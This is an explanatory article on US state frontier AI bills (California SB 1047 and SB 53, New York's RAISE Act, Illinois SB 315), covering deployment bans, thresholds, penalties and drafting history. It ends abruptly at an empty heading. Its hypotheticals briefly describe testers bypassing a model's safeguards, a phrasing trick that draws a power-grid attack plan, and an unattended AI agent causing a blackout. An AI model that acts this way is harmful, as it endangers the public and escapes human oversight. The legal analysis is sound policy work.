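# Bans on deploying frontier AI models that pose unreasonable risk in US state bills

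## What are these bills, and what does a deployment prohibition do?

Frontier AI models are among the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Between 2024 and 2026, the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois sent their governors four major bills regulating the companies that build these models. As first passed, two of the bills contained a deployment prohibition, which makes it unlawful to deploy a model whose risk exceeds a legal standard, regardless of what the developer has disclosed.

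The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to use or release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or very large damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, contained a similar prohibition. California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. New York governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, and the rewritten act has no prohibition. California (SB 53), New York and Illinois (SB 315) have since adopted laws that require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, called frontier AI frameworks, and to report serious incidents.

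The two earlier bills defined "deploy" broadly. A company deployed a model when it made it available to customers or used it internally for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance.

### Why states wrote the rules

States acted because Congress did not. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set out federal policy on AI safety, but an executive order directs government agencies and is no substitute for a statute. The Trump administration then turned federal policy towards deregulation. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts what followed. In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it, while the New York Senate was approving the RAISE Act. That December President Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state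 AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would displace them, which lawyers call preemption. The administration's June 2026 order on pre-release testing made participation voluntary.

The law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the state laws stand until Congress or a court acts. New York's act covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models in those states as everywhere else.

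### Why compute and cost define a frontier model

All of the bills set a threshold based on the computation used to train a model. A model crosses it if training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in total, regardless of how fast they were performed. CSIS traces this figure to Executive Order 14110.

Lawmakers had practical reasons for counting operations. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but a company knows roughly how much computing power it is about to buy. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) tells the state's Department of Technology what to consider when it reviews the definitions each year. A company should be able to tell before training whether the law covers it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the answer.

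SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act included a cost test to keep smaller firms out. They covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing power for training it also cost more than $100 million at market prices. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. Below that price, a model could pass the 10^26 threshold and still fall outside the definition, so the cost test would have exempted more and larger models as prices fell.

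The later laws replaced the cost test with a test of company size. Their heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The California Legislature explained in SB 53's findings that it did this to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

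Training compute is a rough proxy for danger, and it is uncertain how many models exceed the threshold. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen in the band just below. These are outside estimates, and three is probably too low. The list includes no Anthropic models, although concern about the company's Mythos model led the White House in April 2026 to consider government review before release. A compute threshold can also miss smaller models that gain frontier abilities through better training methods. The original text of New York's act partly addressed this by also covering models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or on its outputs, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended act dropped that provision.

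### Four kinds of duty

A law on dangerous models can put four kinds of duty on a developer, and these bills supply an example of each.

- A duty to disclose: SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the moment of release.
- A duty to follow a process: SB 1047 required a written safety and security protocol before training began, and senior staff responsible for seeing that employees kept to it.
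- A duty to take reasonable care, the standard of negligence law, meaning the care a sensible person in the same position would take: SB 1047 required such care in fitting a model with safeguards against critical harm.
- A duty not to deploy above a level of risk: the original RAISE Act barred large developers from any deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Suppose a company finds in testing that its finished model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company publishes the full result, follows its written protocol exactly, and installs every safeguard a careful competitor would. It then releases the model, even though its own testers got around the safeguards in an afternoon.

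The company has met its duty to disclose, since the public knows what the model can do. It has also met its duty to follow a process, unless its protocol forbids releasing such a model. It has a reasonable defence under the duty of care, because it guarded the model as well as a sensible developer could. Only the deployment prohibition makes the release itself an offence, because it applies to the risk that remains after the company has done everything else.

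The line between a duty of care and a prohibition is less sharp than the example suggests. A prosecutor could argue that a sensible company would have withheld the model, and a court might agree. But SB 1047 required care before release in implementing safeguards and making a model's actions traceable, so that argument would have stretched the bill's wording. The California Legislature put all four kinds of duty in one section, which suggests that it expected the prohibition to add something to the others.

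Disclosure and process duties can also make a particular release unlawful, in a weaker sense. For example, the amended RAISE Act bars a large frontier developer from deploying a model in New York until it files a statement of its ownership and contacts and pays a fee. After that, this rule no longer prevents deployment, however dangerous the model is. The table below therefore includes only bans based on risk.

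Under both prohibitions, the developer judged its own model, and no official had to approve it in advance. SB 1047 also required the developer to send the state's attorney general a signed statement of compliance within thirty days after the model's first release. If the attorney general disagreed with the developer's judgement, they could sue for a penalty or for an injunction, a court order that could have required the company to withdraw the model.

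### The bills side by side

The RAISE Act appears twice because the text Hochul signed differs greatly from the text that will take effect. The Illinois entries follow Davis Wright Tremaine, except for the signing date, which comes from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Where a penalty has two figures, the larger is for repeat violations.

| Bill | Dates | Ban based on risk? | Harm threshold | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
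|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Passed August 2024; vetoed 29 September 2024 | Yes | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute; 30% | Never became law |
| RAISE Act as first passed (New York) | Passed June 2025; signed 19 December 2025 | Yes | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or damage of $1 billion or more | $10 million; $30 million | Superseded by the 2026 amendment |
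| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025 | No | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Signed 27 March 2026 | No | Same as SB 53 | $1 million; $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed 6 July 2026 | No | Same as SB 53 | $1 million; $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 |

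SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act (the upper two rows) used the harm threshold to define which releases they forbade, while the later laws use it to define which risks a company must assess and write about. The casualty figure fell from 100 to just over 50 between the two New York texts, so by that measure the amended act covers somewhat smaller disasters, though its consequences for companies are much lighter.

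Penalties also shrank. The enacted laws cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, whatever the model cost. SB 1047 would have set the cap at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $100 million of training compute, those caps come to $10 million and $30 million, the same as in the first RAISE Act. For $1 billion of compute, the first cap would have been $100 million. SB 1047's penalty was also harder to trigger than the first RAISE Act's, since it applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

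SB 53 is the only one of these laws that developers already have to obey, and California is still working out how to apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, November 2026) lists open choices, including which companies such a law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

### A veto and a chapter amendment

The two governors rejected the prohibitions in different ways. California's governor can sign or veto a bill that passes both houses, but cannot strike out one clause of a bill like SB 1047 and sign the rest. Newsom had until 30 September to act on bills that reached him at the end of the 2024 session, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024), and he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September (Brookings, 2024). A vetoed bill goes back to the house where it started, and the legislature can still make it law with a two-thirds vote in each house.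 The last entry for SB 1047 in the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows it back in the Senate on the day of the veto, with consideration of the veto pending. The veto also blocked the rest of the bill, including the yearly independent audit and the protections for whistleblowers. Newsom then convened a group of experts to advise on a new approach, and SB 53 followed a year later.

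In New York, the governor can sign a bill in exchange for the legislature's agreement to pass specific changes in the next session. Each signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws, and a later bill that changes it is called a chapter amendment. According to Cooley, Governor Hochul's approval memo for the RAISE Act listed her concerns and made her signature conditional on such a deal. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 lists it as Approval Memo 76, of 19 December 2025. The resulting amendment, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the entire article that the first act added to the state's business law and replaces it with a new article under the same name and number.

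The bargain is political, so the first bill stands as signed until the second one passes. The original RAISE Act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by the calendar was 19 March 2026. Hochul did not sign the amendment moving that date to January 2027 until 27 March. Unless something else postponed it, New York had a deployment prohibition in force for about a week.

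*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in AGORA's online collection of AI laws and policies, marks the act as enacted and describes it as prohibiting deployments that pose critical harm risks. That description is accurate for the text Hochul signed in December 2025 but not for the text that takes effect in January 2027.

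## What did California's SB 1047 forbid?

SB 1047's deployment prohibition, section 22603(c) of the final bill, would have barred a developer from using a covered model (the bill's term for a frontier model), or making one available to others, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. How broadly this applied would have depended on definitions elsewhere in the bill. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the full text.

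### Who it bound, and what counted as use or release

The ban applied only to the "developer", meaning whoever carried out the initial training of the model. A company also became a developer if it fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing power. A firm that rented access to a model and built a product on it had no duty under the ban, however risky the product. The definition also excluded government agencies, but it covered companies based outside California because it had no location requirement.

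The bill exempted training, "reasonable evaluation" and legal compliance, so a company could test a model for dangerous abilities in its own labs, whatever the tests revealed. It could not use a model that failed those tests to write software for its other products. Using the finished model to help train its successor would probably have been forbidden too, since the exemption covered only the training of the covered model itself. The bill did not define "reasonable evaluation", though a company would struggle to defend a test that endangered the public.

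The ban on release covered making a model available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use", which included both paid access and free downloads. Because of the word "foreseeably", it would presumably also have applied to a developer that gave a model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run it) to a loose group of testers who were likely to pass them on.

As worded, the ban applied for as long as the developer used the model or kept it available, so a release that was lawful at first could have become unlawful if the risk grew. The bill also required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards every year. Its requirements did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

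### Copies and modified versions

The ban extended to "covered model derivatives". These included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered after training in ways other than fine-tuning, such as by giving the model new tools. Without this extension, a developer could have released a model that was harmless as shipped but easy to make dangerous. The developer's testing procedure also had to address what other people might do to the model later.

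It is less clear whether the bill covered fine-tuned copies. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide written by the bill's supporters, describes a derivative as any copy or modified version. The final definition covers copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but it also specifies a fine-tuning cost above $10 million. Read literally, that excludes a copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars, which is the most likely way for someone to remove a model's safeguards. The July draft had no cost figure in that part of the definition, so the exclusion looks like a drafting error introduced in August.

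The gap might not have mattered much, because the ban also covered the risk that the original model would "materially enable" a critical harm. A model that anyone could cheaply convert into a weapon arguably does that. The bill also required courts to interpret it broadly, in line with its purposes.

### What counted as a critical harm

The bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
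- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

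The bill did not define how many deaths or injuries counted as "mass casualties". The weapons category had no alternative threshold in dollars, so a radiological attack that made a business district unusable but hurt few people would have had to qualify under the fourth category. The cyberattack category covered only attacks on infrastructure that mattered to safety, health or the economy in California.

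Three exclusions narrowed the list of harms. The first removed harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. The July draft had excluded anything "publicly accessible", which could have included material that only a specialist would find or understand. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, gave the example of a model that combined obscure virology papers into a method for building and releasing a bioweapon. The bill would still cover that model, even though each paper was public.

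The second exclusion covered harm done by a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to do the harm. The third covered harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. According to the supporters' summary, judges would often apply a "but-for" test here, asking whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer's actions. Under that test, a company would have had a defence if a terrorist could have got equal help from a rival's model already on the market. Each release of a dangerous model would have strengthened that defence, so the ban would have most restricted the first developer to reach a new level of danger.

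### Could a careful developer still break the law?

Alongside the ban, SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to implement appropriate measures against unreasonable risks before training a model (section 22603(a)(8)) and appropriate safeguards before using or releasing it (section 22603(b)(3)). In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its safety and security protocol, whether it had followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive.

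The ban in section 22603(c) depends only on whether there is an unreasonable risk, and its text does not mention care, knowledge or intent. A developer that knew its safeguards were the best available but did not work would have satisfied the duties of care and still breached the ban.

The ban is harder to apply when a developer does not know its model is dangerous. A lab might spend four months testing a model with outside experts, find nothing alarming and release it. Five weeks later, a university group might discover a way of phrasing requests that gets the model to produce a working plan for shutting down a power grid. The danger was present at release, so on a literal reading the lab would have been breaking the law for five weeks, even though it had taken care.

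A court might not have gone that far. The supporters' summary defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. If that person knows only what the developer could have known, a danger the developer could not have known about is not an unreasonable risk, and the ban is close to an ordinary negligence standard. Calvin also wrote that the sponsors adopted "reasonable care" partly because developers could not foresee every harm. That reason fits poorly with holding developers liable for unforeseeable harms. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, likewise summarised the bill as a law about failing to take reasonable care.

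However, when the legislature amended the bill in August 2024, it added "reasonable care" to the duties on either side of the ban but not to the ban itself, which it also rewrote. Judges often treat such differences as deliberate, so the literal reading seems better. How much it mattered would have depended on what a court could do to a company that had broken the rule innocently.

### Penalties, injunctions and shutdown

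Only the attorney general could sue to enforce the ban. Under section 22606, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty only for violations from 1 January 2026 that caused death, bodily injury, harm to property or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so a company that released a model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe could face the penalty if the release led to one injury. thezvi's guide describes fines as requiring critical harm, which is narrower than the final text.

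For a model with $100 million of training compute, the bill would have capped penalties at $10 million (10%) for a first violation and $30 million (30%) for a second. These were roughly the lowest caps for a model trained from scratch, because the bill covered such models only if their compute cost more than $100 million. A $10 million penalty is 2% of the $500 million in damage that made a cyberattack a critical harm. However, the attorney general could also seek monetary and punitive damages, and the bill voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers.

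Injunctions had no such condition, so the attorney general could ask a court for one over any violation, before anyone was hurt. Calvin argued that the bar would still be high, because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Mass casualties are irreparable, so the dispute would have been over whether the threat was real. In the power grid example, a court would probably have ordered the developer to withdraw or fix the model. It could also have imposed a penalty if someone had used the plan or the threat had become imminent.

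SB 1047 included rules to help the attorney general learn of risks that might justify an injunction. Before training a model, a developer had to publish its safety protocol with sensitive parts removed, and the attorney general could demand the full version. The bill protected employees who reported dangerous models from retaliation. It also required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and have outside auditors check their compliance each year from 2026. Each developer had to send the attorney general a signed statement assessing the critical harms its model might cause and the chance that its protocol would fail to prevent them.

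Companies would have had to submit that statement within thirty days of first releasing the model or first using it for a non-exempt purpose, including internal use. If a company began using a model on its own software in January and planned to sell access in April, the attorney general would have had its risk assessment by early March at the latest. A company that released a model as soon as testing ended would have given the attorney general no advance notice.

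Before it began training, a developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model, and every derivative under its control. The bill did not say when a shutdown had to happen, but the developer had to describe in its protocol the conditions in which it would carry one out, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. This requirement was relevant to the ban in practice because a company able to switch off its model could obey a court order at once.

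The bill's shutdown requirement did not cover copies of a model outside the developer's control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) assured open-source developers that models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch. Because of the same limit, an injunction could do little about weights that a company had already published, so for those models the ban could only have worked before release.

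### How the drafts changed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions up to the one that reached the governor. The first, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), centred on a "positive safety determination". A developer made one by concluding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or came close to having, a "hazardous capability", while leaving a margin for safety and allowing for later modifications. A hazardous capability was an ability to enable one of the listed harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model, even if the ability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

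Before training a model, developers had to consider whether they could make a positive determination that it would not have hazardous capabilities. One way to do so was to show that the planned model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly had no such capabilities. The developer then certified its reasons under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. A developer that could not make a positive determination needed a full safety protocol. It could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and it could not begin commercial, public or widespread use if such a risk remained after training.

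The ban on release was in the bill from the start, alongside a stronger rule that could have prevented a model from being built. Unlike the final bill, the first draft exempted models with a valid positive determination from the release ban. A developer could not rely on an unreasonable determination, such as one that ignored weaknesses in testing that others had already identified.

Legislators dismantled this structure in stages. The April print of the bill authorised developers to make the determination, where the bill had previously required them to consider it. The exemption later became the "limited duty exemption", and in June the Assembly privacy committee proposed removing it. Wiener accepted the change at the hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript. From then on, the release ban applied to every covered model. By this point the bill no longer banned training. In its analysis,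 the committee described the remaining prohibition as one for "extreme cases" and said that the bill did not create a licensing regime.

The August amendments changed the bill's standard of conduct from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The draft of 3 July, which LegiScan reproduces, required a protocol that gave reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. The draft said this did not mean full or practical certainty, but the developer still needed good grounds to expect a safe result. Reasonable care concerns only how the developer behaves, so after the change the ban was the only rule in the section that depended on how dangerous the model itself was.

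The July draft of the ban covered only commercial or public use, but the final bill also covered internal use. The other change favoured developers. The July draft forbade release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm, and the final bill changed this to "will cause or materially enable". The narrower phrase made the ban easier to defend, because almost any capable system can contribute something to a disaster.

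Under the July version of the bill, the attorney general could seek penalties for any violation, but a court could order a shutdown, deletion or other injunction only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The final bill moved that condition from injunctions to penalties and no longer explicitly mentioned shutdown or deletion. These changes made violations harder to punish but made it easier to stop a release early.

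Lawmakers also removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have issued safety guidance, reviewed developers' certifications and advised the attorney general on possible violations. Under the amended bill, the existing Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds, issued guidance and made rules for auditors, with approval from a Board of Frontier Models expanded from five members to nine. No agency was assigned to advise the attorney general, whose lawyers would have had to decide whether a model's risk was unreasonable without a standing technical staff to consult.

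The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to Tech Policy Press, and the Senate passed it the next day.

### What Anthropic asked for

Many of the August changes followed a letter from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if lawmakers adopted a list of amendments. It mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It said that AI safety was too young a field for the state to know which precautions worked, and that applying its own safety policy, then less than a year old, to a first product launch had exposed many ambiguities.

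Anthropic proposed deterrence as the alternative. Developers would publish their own protocols, and the state would mainly check that they were honest about them. If a catastrophe followed and a weak protocol had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability. Anthropic accepted that courts would not blame a laptop maker for an attack planned on its laptop, but argued that AI developers have a duty to try to prevent such uses because they can train their products to refuse them. Deterrence, however, depends on a company fearing a lawsuit that comes after the mass casualties, when the damages may exceed what the company can pay.

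According to Pluribus News, Wiener said the amendments addressed Anthropic's core concerns but did not reflect "100%" of its requests. The table compares the main requests with the final bill.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, though the Government Operations Agency received more powers than Anthropic proposed |
| Before harm occurs, enforce only against missing, unimplemented or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly met: penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions did not |
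| Consider the quality of a developer's protocol when judging reasonable care | Met |
| Remove references to perjury | Met |
| Fix wording that might have prevented outside testing of an untested model | Met, through the exemption for training and reasonable evaluation |
| Delete the rules on uniform pricing | Met |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly met: $10 million, alongside the compute threshold |
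| Replace deletion of weights as a remedy with secure storage of a few copies | Partly met: the bill no longer mentioned deletion, but courts could order any relief they thought appropriate |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm and exclude US military and intelligence operations | Not met |
| Delete the customer checks required of cloud providers | Not met |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Not met: 72 hours |
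| Limit whistleblower rules to protocol breaches and false statements, and to direct employees | Mostly not met, though contractors could use the developer's internal reporting process |

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between its original form and the version the company had proposed. It believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. The benefits it listed were the mandatory protocols, honesty about them, clearer liability and an incentive to develop the science of risk reduction. Its remaining concerns included the new auditing rules and the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred, which it called "a vector for overreach". Lawmakers amended the bill again the next day.

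Neither letter explicitly objected to the release ban, but Anthropic's July proposal would have weakened it considerably. If a model made it somewhat easier to build a biological weapon, so that an attack became likely at some point in the next few years, the risk might well be unreasonable but would be hard to call imminent. The attorney general could have gone to court in the week of release under the final bill, but would probably have had to wait under Anthropic's proposal.

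## What did New York's RAISE Act forbid when it first passed?

Section 1421(2) of the RAISE Act barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...". The prohibition was a single sentence, so its reach depended on the act's definitions. Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025, according to *S 6953*, a page on the legislative tracker Plural. They passed the third version, or "print", numbered S6953-B by the New York State Senate, and Governor Hochul signed that text in December.

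### The ban and the duty beside it

A companion provision, section 1421(1)(e), required a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a model. Many dangerous releases would have breached both provisions, but the attorney general would have needed different evidence for each. The attorney general could have pointed to a missing safeguard, such as a filter that every competitor used, to prove a breach of the safeguards duty. For the ban, the attorney general would have had to show how much risk remained with the developer's safeguards in place.

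Both provisions are under the heading "Transparency requirements", although neither requires a company to disclose anything. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper calls such duties "fundamentally different" from a requirement to describe risks.

The ban did not mention what the developer knew or how much care it took. The same section forbade developers to "knowingly" make false statements in their safety documents, so legislators could have limited the ban to knowing violations too. The act also never used the phrase "reasonable care", which appears in SB 1047 both before and after that bill's own ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes a ban on releasing models that the developer had determined to be too risky, but the act did not require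 such a determination, so a company that ran no tests could still have broken the ban.

A developer could have used the word "create" to argue that its release added no new risk if rival models already gave attackers the same help.

### Which companies and which uses it covered

The act defined a "large developer" as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. An ordinary frontier model had to cost more than $100 million, so a company that trained one met both conditions. The total mattered for companies that made only distilled models, which the act covered if they cost more than $5 million each. A company that spent $20 million on each distilled model would have become a large developer with its sixth.

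Only the final training run counted towards these costs, priced at average published cloud rates, so a company could leave out its experiments and failed runs. The act exempted accredited universities doing academic research, and its definition of a "person" excluded government bodies. If a developer sold all its rights in a model, its duties passed to the buyer.

Like SB 1047, the act did not cover a start-up that built a product on someone else's model. It lacked SB 1047's rule that a company could become the developer of another firm's model by heavily fine-tuning it. However, its ban on large developers deploying "a frontier model" was not limited to models they had trained themselves. If a company had trained a frontier model and also hosted a rival's on its cloud service, the ban would have covered both.

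The RAISE Act counted internal use as deployment, as SB 1047 did. It also counted making a model foreseeably available to even one third party. SB 1047 covered release for commercial, public or foreseeably public use, so it might not have covered a free transfer to one trusted partner.

The act did not count training, evaluation or legal compliance as deployment. The bill's first version, which the New York State Senate published in March 2025, exempted these activities only "as reasonably necessary". Legislators later removed that limit, so a company could have tried to call a preview for thousands of outside users an evaluation. A court might well have rejected that argument, though it could have done so more easily under SB 1047, which exempted "reasonable evaluation". As under SB 1047, the exception for training covered only the model being trained, so using a finished model to help build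 its successor probably counted as deployment.

### Two routes to a critical harm

A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to have caused or materially enabled it, by one of two routes:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
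- conduct by an AI model, with "no meaningful human intervention", that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counted.

SB 1047 also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and other harms of comparable severity. New York's list had no catch-all, so the ban did not cover a disaster that came about in any way other than the two listed, however large it was.

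The amended act counts only damage from a single incident, but the original New York definition had no such limit. If a model, without supervision, had tricked a million people into sending it $1,000 each, the thefts would have totaled $1 billion and arguably met the definition, even though no single loss was large. The original also lacked SB 1047's exclusion for information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so a developer whose model provided such information would have had to argue that the model had not "materially enabled" the harm.

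### When a person misuses the model

The definition of critical harm ends with a rule about any "intervening human actor", such as a terrorist who uses the model. Harm that such a person inflicted counted against the developer only if all of these conditions held:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
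- alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The rule would have applied to most cases on the weapons route, because a person usually builds and uses the weapon. The rule concerns harm that has already happened, so it is also awkward to combine with a ban based on risk. A court would have had to imagine the attack and ask whether it would have met the three conditions.

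The word "probable" could have excluded many serious risks. Suppose a developer believes that releasing its model carries a 2% chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people. That is 200 expected deaths, twice the act's threshold. The attack is foreseeable but not probable in the everyday sense, so on that reading this risk would not have made the release unlawful. Lawyers sometimes use "probable consequence" more loosely, to mean whatever tends to follow from an act. A court might have preferred the looser meaning, since the weapons route would rarely have applied under the everyday one.

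The third condition causes a stranger problem. Suppose again that a company releases a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, after its own testers got around the safeguards in an afternoon. If no better design, security measure or protocol was reasonably available, the third condition is not met and the resulting deaths are not a critical harm. The company's defence would have been strongest where effective safeguards were least available, which is when a ban on release adds the most to a duty to install safeguards.

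The attorney general could have replied that a decision to withhold a model is a safety protocol, or that training the model without the dangerous biology data is an alternative design. This is a good reply, because the act defined a protocol by whether it would appropriately reduce the risk, which withholding a model does. But it would have required a generous reading of a sentence meant to limit developers' liability.

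None of this applied when a model did the harm by itself. In that case, the developer could not rely on an intervening person's choices, and whether the ban applied depended only on the risk.

### Penalties and lawsuits

The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation of section 1421 and up to $30 million for any later one, depending on severity. They could also ask a court for an injunction or a declaration that a deployment was unlawful. They could do all this before anyone was harmed, whereas SB 1047 required actual harm or an imminent threat for a penalty. The act did not specify whether one release that breached both the ban and the safeguards duty was one violation or two, which could have determined whether the higher cap applied.

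The first print had set the caps at 5% and 15% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train all its frontier models. The fixed amounts that replaced them were lower for any developer that had spent more than $200 million. For a developer that had spent $2 billion, the first cap fell from $100 million to $10 million.

Private citizens could not sue under the act. It left other laws intact, so victims of a disaster could still have sued for negligence and might have cited a breach of the ban as evidence. The developer kept the right to argue that someone else was responsible.

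The act would have given an attorney general less help in stopping a release early than California's SB 1047. A developer had to show officials its safety and security protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. But it did not have to send those records to anyone, or file a signed assessment of its model's risks, as SB 1047 required. It also did not have to be able to shut its model down.

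### Both bans applied to one cyberattack

The table sets the two prohibitions side by side.

| | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act, as first passed |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Use; commercial, public or foreseeably public release | Use; making the model available to one or more third parties |
| Exceptions | Training and reasonable evaluation of the model; legal compliance; strict conflict with a federal contract | Training or developing the model; evaluating any frontier model; legal compliance |
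| Routes to critical harm | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited human oversight; comparable harms | Weapons of mass destruction; crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention |
| Threshold | Mass casualties (no figure) or, for cyberattacks and crimes by a model, $500 million | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
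| Misuse by other people | Counts if the developer's actions caused or materially enabled the harm | Counts only under the three conditions |
| Harm or imminent threat needed for a penalty? | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million |

The difference in routes matters most for cyberattacks. Suppose a developer releases a new model after its testers find that it can locate weaknesses in the software that runs power substations and write exact instructions for exploiting them. Six people spend a month using it to plan an attack on the grids of California and New York. They choose the targets, check each step and launch the attack themselves. The blackout does $1.4 billion of damage and kills few people.

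This case fits SB 1047's cyberattack category because the model gave precise instructions, the target was critical infrastructure, and the damage was far above $500 million. The developer could still have argued that the risk was reasonable, or that the six could have gotten the same help elsewhere. California's attorney general could have asked for an injunction in the week of release, and for a penalty once the attack was imminent or had happened.

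Under the New York act, the same blackout is not a critical harm, even though it cost more than $1 billion. Nobody used a listed weapon, and six people directed every stage, which is plainly meaningful human intervention. The risk of such a blackout therefore did not trigger the ban on release. The safeguards duty did not cover this risk either, because it relied on the same definition.

Suppose the six people give the model one instruction, to black out both states, and leave it to work unattended for nine hours. New York's attorney general could have argued that nobody meaningfully intervened after the first message. The developer could have replied that choosing the target was a meaningful intervention, or that, if the choice was so important, the six people inflicted the harm, so the three conditions for misuse apply. The act gave little guidance on how much direction a person can give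 before an AI agent's crime becomes the person's own, so a court would have had to decide.

In practice, the gap might have been smaller than it appears in the first version of the case. The ban concerned everything a deployment might lead to, and a model that can write such instructions for people may be able to carry them out itself when someone connects it to the right tools. The attorney general could have based a case on that ability, but would have needed evidence of what the model did without supervision.

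### What changed between the prints

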